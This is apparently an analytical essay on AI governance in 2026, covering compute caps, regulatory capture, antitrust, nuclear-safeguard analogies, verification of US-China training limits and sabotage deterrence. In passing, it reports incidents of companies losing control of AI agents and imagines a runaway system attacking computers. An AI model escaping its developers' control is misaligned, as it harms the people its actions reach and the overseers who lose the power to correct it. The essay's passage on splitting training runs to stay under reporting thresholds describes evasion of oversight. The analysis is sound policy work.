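Lifland supports the assessments, testing and resident evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block a model. But he would rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research than ask officials to decide, model by model, whether the safety work is good enough. METR's review strengthens his case. If expert reviewers with unusual access can't tell whether a company would notice a higher risk, an official will struggle to defend a decision to stop a training run worth billions of dollars. A compute cap is crude, but officials could at least measure whether a company had broken it.

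His larger objection is that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China. If only the United States slowed down, China would catch up before the work was done. Amodei's plan makes sense if the remaining problems need months of careful engineering, but if they need decades, it only postpones the question of a ban.

Congress would have to pass such a law, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. Lotz expects pressure for restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts after the midterm elections.

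### Capture and collusion

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because risk assessments and resident evaluators cost money that Anthropic has and a new company may not. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha believes Amodei is earnest but also points to Anthropic's commercial interest in how governments treat frontier AI.

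However, parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. The waiting period would most hurt the company with the best model, which would often be Anthropic. A company trying to protect itself would also normally want one federal law instead of fifty state ones, as well as protection from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both. Licensing outside testers is easier to abuse, because the companies will know more about testing than the officials who write the requirements. A law could limit the harm to newcomers by exempting small developers, as California's does.

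Businesses can also capture policy by weakening it. PPC Land reports that the federal review period fell from 90 days to 30 after Sacks and others objected.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). An agreement to release products more slowly could leave customers worse off. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance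 from regulators.

A law is also the best answer to this charge. American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even when they ask jointly, and if a law required a waiting period, companies would not need to agree on one privately. If the accord's signatories instead used their regular meetings to agree on how fast to develop models, they would come much closer to violating antitrust law than any of their leaders did by making speeches.

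### Resilience instead of control

Some researchers think that supervising a few companies can't work for long, and would rather make society harder to hurt. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues this in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). As training gets cheaper, a dangerous new ability spreads from a few companies to almost anyone, and Toner calls the time this takes an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use that time to prepare, for instance by screening DNA orders, watching for disease outbreaks and repairing insecure software. She argues that stopping the spread permanently would take more and more surveillance.

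In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy for different reasons. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but organisations take decades to change how they work and move most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous, so society would have time to adjust. They also argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a legitimate one. A marketing department and a fraudster might both ask for a persuasive email, so improving email filters is more useful than making the model refuse. They think restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies getting it right.

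The events of 2026 support them in some ways. Open-weight models stayed only months behind the best closed ones, so controls on leading companies do not fully contain AI capabilities. Models are also still worse at real jobs than their test scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. Even the July attack partly fits their view, because Hugging Face suffered limited damage and California's complaint describes ordinary carelessness that basic precautions could have prevented.

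The evidence on speed gives Narayanan and Kapoor less support. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that software companies always adopt new tools early and that hospitals and courts will not. But fast adoption matters most at AI companies, because it speeds up AI development.

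The buffers may also be too short to prepare defences. The revised American rules on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after Trump ordered them. If an open-weight model with a dangerous biological ability followed the first closed one by six months or a year, the defence that Toner recommends would be ready long after the threat appeared. Supervising the leading companies could lengthen the buffer somewhat, for example by delaying the release of weights.

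A buffer doesn't protect against the first developer losing control of its own system. Toner's argument is about misuse, where the danger grows as an ability spreads from a few careful people to many careless ones. The harm in July came from one of the few companies at the frontier while it was safety-testing its own unreleased models.

### How this compares with nuclear safeguards

| | Nuclear safeguards | AI in late 2026 | Amodei's plan |
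|---|---|---|---|
| What is declared? | All civil nuclear material, and the design of each plant | Safety frameworks, some risk assessments and some incidents | A risk assessment for every new frontier model, and serious incidents |
| Who inspects? | Staff of an international agency | Auditors the company hires; in Europe, the Commission can demand access | Government or licensed testers, and resident evaluators |
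| Who can say no? | National regulators; the IAEA can only report a state | In Europe, the Commission; in the United States, a court after a lawsuit | A government agency, before training or use |

Nuclear inspectors begin with a list of everything they are supposed to find, but no AI regulator has a comparable list of chips, training runs or models in internal use. California's dispute with OpenAI resembles the problem in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors saw only what the state chose to declare. Resident evaluators could help a great deal, because someone who works in the building, reads the internal messages and talks to the engineers would have better access than IAEA inspectors have had in most countries.

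Resident evaluators could usefully report that a company had skipped a test or ignored a warning. But they would still have no threshold comparable to the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use, so whether a model that passed every test is safe would remain a matter of judgement.

Amodei's plan would give a national regulator more power than the IAEA has ever had. But nuclear safeguards reassure other countries because the inspectors don't work for the government they are inspecting. Even if Congress passed the whole plan, China would have only the US government's assurance that American companies were obeying it. The Trump administration rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

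## Could rival states agree on limits to AI training and verify them?

An agreement between the United States and China would need checks that neither government controls alone. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, worked through a deliberately demanding example. Both countries would prohibit any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of compute unless they had declared it in advance and it was monitored. Companies could still train models of any size, as long as the rival government knew about them.

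The closest Cold War precedent is probably a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile. The agreement made each side less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though it didn't limit missiles. Satellites could detect an unannounced launch, whereas an undeclared training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

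Daley's agreement makes sense only if both governments dislike surprises more than they value secrecy. He thinks this is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become a permanent monopoly. A country that expected to gain such a monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

### What could each check show?

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something didn't match.

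| Check | What it shows | What it may give away | What it misses | Does it exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing a country could do | Shortages, and how fast it could expand | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Sales and export records, but no shared register |
| Locating data centres | Where a large run could happen | Possible targets for an attack | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Yes, for the largest sites |
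| Tamper-evident logs | How heavily an operator says it used its chips | The pace of a laboratory's experiments | Chips outside the system, and false entries | The method is standard, but no treaty uses it |
| Cryptographic proof of chip use | That the chips' work fits the declaration | Little from one proof, more from a long series | Chips without the feature | Only parts of it |
| Managed access | Whether a site matches its records | Layout, staffing and unrelated work | Whatever the host moved beforehand | At nuclear and chemical sites, but not for an AI treaty |
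| Joint secretariat | Whether all the evidence agrees | Everything it stores, if spies get in | Projects that leave no trace in its records | No |

The other checks depend on the count, because a log covers only registered chips. If a country had computing power equal to 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and the register missed 2% of it, the missing chips would equal 100,000 H100s, enough for a very large training run. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plutonium plants.

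In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to change every later one too. An operator that regularly sends the latest code to the secretariat can keep the log private but can't rewrite it unnoticed. However, the code doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

Better evidence could come from the chip itself, which would sign statements about its work with a secret key that its owner can't read. Recent Nvidia chips can already prove in this way that they are genuine and running approved software. Proving how much a chip contributed to a training run is harder and would probably require hardware changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists such changes among the parts of its own plan that are least ready for use.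 A government that owns the chips might also extract the keys, given time and a good laboratory.

Chemical companies already use managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see. Managed access would be harder at a data centre because the same machines may run both permitted and forbidden work.

### How much warning would there be?

Anyone can copy a trained model, so catching a run after it ends "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. How early the secretariat must notice depends on the threshold and the size of the cluster. Regulatory proposals often use 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues. A higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, where California's law begins, is more generous to the inspectors. The time to reach it is

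t = C ÷ (N × r)

where:

- C is the threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP;
- N is the number of chips, in H100-equivalents;
- r is the useful work that each H100-equivalent does, about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

With 100,000 H100-equivalents, t is 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰, or a million seconds (about 12 days). Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so about 44,000 B200s would take the same time. The table assumes that each B200 uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

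| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to train an equally capable model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 1 gigawatt | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 90 megawatts | 12 days | 1.4 days |
| 10,000 | 9 megawatts | 116 days | 14 days |
| 1,000 | 0.9 megawatts | 3.2 years | 145 days |

Many real runs do less than half as much useful work per chip, so these times could easily be two or three times longer. Even so, occasional visits would be too slow for the largest sites. Monthly checks would catch a run before it crossed the threshold only if the cluster had fewer than about 39,000 H100-equivalents. For larger clusters, the secretariat would need reports during training, which Daley recommends.

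The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. After two years, an equally capable model would need only an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would no longer have to declare the run.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. The European Commission can adjust its own threshold, but under Daley's agreement the United States and China would both have to approve each change. A government whose companies had found a more efficient method would have a reason to delay approval.

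Splitting the work is another way around the rule. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each could train one model together, each doing only a tenth of the threshold amount. If slow connections between them wasted a fifth of the chips' time, the run would take about 14 days instead of 12. A developer could also stop just below the threshold, save the model and call the next stage a new run. The rule would therefore have to count the total training behind a model, wherever and whenever it happened, which is hard if several companies or countries share the work.

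Counting training compute would also miss any improvement a finished model gets from computing for longer before it answers. Daley accepts that training compute is a temporary warning sign and wants the agreement to change what it monitors as the technology changes.

### Daley's three warnings

Daley takes three warnings for AI from the history of arms control, including the failed talks on a complete nuclear test ban.

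The first is the transparency-security trade-off. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power and which sites do national security work.

Daley also warns that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. A rival may be able to use a series of harmless-looking reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. If it combines the reports with information about the laboratory's power use, hiring and publications, it may also work out when the next model is due. The rival can store the data and study it again later with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what the data might reveal in the future.

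The third warning is that people must still decide how much certainty is enough, however good their instruments are. Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the best conditions for cheating and said that any remaining doubt was reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard it was to muffle a test and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides relied on real science, but it couldn't settle how much risk to accept.

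These problems can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying shares less data, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Critics in the rival country then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this happens when the tool improves detection but also makes the information inspectors gather more useful in a war.

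History supports the first and third warnings better than the second. Better satellites helped make SALT I possible, and the two sides didn't have to negotiate access because neither could refuse the other's satellites. The X-ray sensor used under the INF Treaty did require consent, but it disclosed little. Daley doesn't give a case in which better data analysis ruined an agreement. His worry is still reasonable for AI, because today's systems can combine scattered information with far less effort than Cold War analysts could.

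### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways while keeping sensitive information confidential. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

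Having several methods helps even if each is weak. If each of six methods had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, at least one would expose it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). That figure is probably too high, since a government hiding a project would try to defeat all six at once. Baker and colleagues said that many of the tools still had to be built or tested against serious attack.

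Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build limits into the chips, which could reduce the need to watch what people do with them. A chip might stop working after a certain number of operations unless it received a new licence. Or it might exchange data quickly only with a small fixed group of other chips, which would make it much less useful for a very large training run. An inspector would check that the limit was in place and would not need to see the work.

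The licensing version is politically difficult because whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's computers. Fixed groups avoid that problem, but they would block declared training runs as well as secret ones, so they would suit a cap or the draft ban agreement better than Daley's arrangement.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaking from six narrow verification tasks but didn't test a whole system against a hostile state. He wants the inspected country to be able to confirm what monitors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that no such requirement can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

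He would also start joint tests before governments fix their positions. American and Chinese agencies, companies and independent scientists could try out each method and report how much it detects, how much sensitive information it leaks and how uncertain the results are. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for two decades, developing methods that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty later used. AI verification would need much shorter cycles, but the tests could begin without a treaty, and negotiators would learn something useful even from a method that failed.

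### Do the rivals have to be equals?

The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that arms control is the wrong model for AI. In its view, AI is an industrial competition over compute, chip factories, talent and energy, and arms control's method of counting and capping was not designed for that. This is a good objection to treating AI as one class of weapon, but it is weaker against Daley's proposal, which would count chips and let the competition continue.

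A related argument is that rivals limit arms only once they are roughly equal, so the United States should widen its lead first and negotiate later. The superpowers' history seems to support the first part. American policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to lock in a nuclear advantage, and the main limits came after the Soviet Union had largely caught up, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts. Other agreements fit the claim less well:

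| Agreement | How unequal were the parties? |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five members could keep nuclear weapons and the rest could not have them |
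| INF Treaty, 1987 | Overall forces were roughly equal, but the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles |

The claim holds fairly well for caps on the superpowers' long-range missiles, but not for arms control in general. A weaker country may accept worse terms if an open race would leave it further behind. Those terms can cause resentment, and Japan eventually abandoned the naval limits.

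Parity should matter even less for a system of warnings, since neither side gives up any capability. Daley expects the country that is behind to welcome warnings, and a leading country that hopes for a decisive win to prefer keeping its plans secret. If so, American reluctance may be a bigger obstacle to such a system than China's weaker position.

There is some case for building strength before negotiating. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out, but they returned in 1985, and the two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987. However, NATO was responding to Soviet missiles already in place, so it was restoring a balance. The Baruch Plan is a closer match for negotiating with a large lead, and the Soviet Union responded to it by continuing to build its own bomb.

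Widening the lead could also make verification harder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If export controls push China to make more of its own chips, a growing share of its supply will come from factories whose records only China holds. Controls may give the United States more time, but they could also leave it with a less reliable count of China's chips when it wants to negotiate.

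### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round of talks by November, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China added in its statement that AI "must be kept under human control".

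They set no limits on AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the practical steps could keep problems from escalating.

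Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreement includes no verification or enforcement. That makes it a voluntary confidence-building measure, like those used to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War, rather than arms control. The nuclear hotline was useful without verification, and an AI channel could be too if a runaway system in one country began attacking computers in the other.

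The channel still needs rules. Before the November talks, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two countries first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what would happen if a side failed to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of 17 November did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

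A government also can't pass on information that its companies don't share with it. California accuses OpenAI of not publicly disclosing most of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. Unless American companies have a firm duty to report such incidents to their own government, the channel could go unused during the incidents that matter most.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position may be sincere, but it also suits China, because a country that is behind in AI loses less if everyone becomes more careful.

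Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This principle was the main public result, and it extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Other countries would find it hard to check compliance, since an attack looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the decision or just pressed a button to approve it.

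The dialogue between officials was less visible. In a Caixin column on 24 November, the writer Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month. Abiri argued that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Earlier in November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

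### What would happen to a cheat?

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. The response could begin with extra inspections and move on to suspending access to each other's markets. Gradual penalties leave room for mistakes and for violations that a country can correct. But the United States and China already restrict trade over many other disputes, so a new restriction might not look like a penalty specifically for secret training.

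In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a harsher deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Countries would expect this and so would not try. They thought this deterrence largely existed already, because data centres are easy to damage. They advised governments to make their warnings clear and build data centres away from cities.

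The proposal's main advantage is that it doesn't require a treaty or trust. Sabotage can also delay a project without starting a war. Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran did not go to war over it. But the attack only delayed Iran's program, because Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium.

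Threatening sabotage is less stable than threatening nuclear retaliation. A country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded. Because a gigawatt data centre reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in a day in the calculation above, a government that waited for proof might be too late, but if it acted on suspicion it might attack a harmless project. The threat may also not be believable, because bombing a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

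The threat of sabotage would also give countries a reason to hide their chips and models. A government that expected sabotage would spread its chips over more sites, bury some of them and keep copies of its models elsewhere. Daley's agreement depends on a register of chips and data centres, but the government would be reluctant to hand one over because it could be used to choose targets. Iran still keeps inspectors out of the declared nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.
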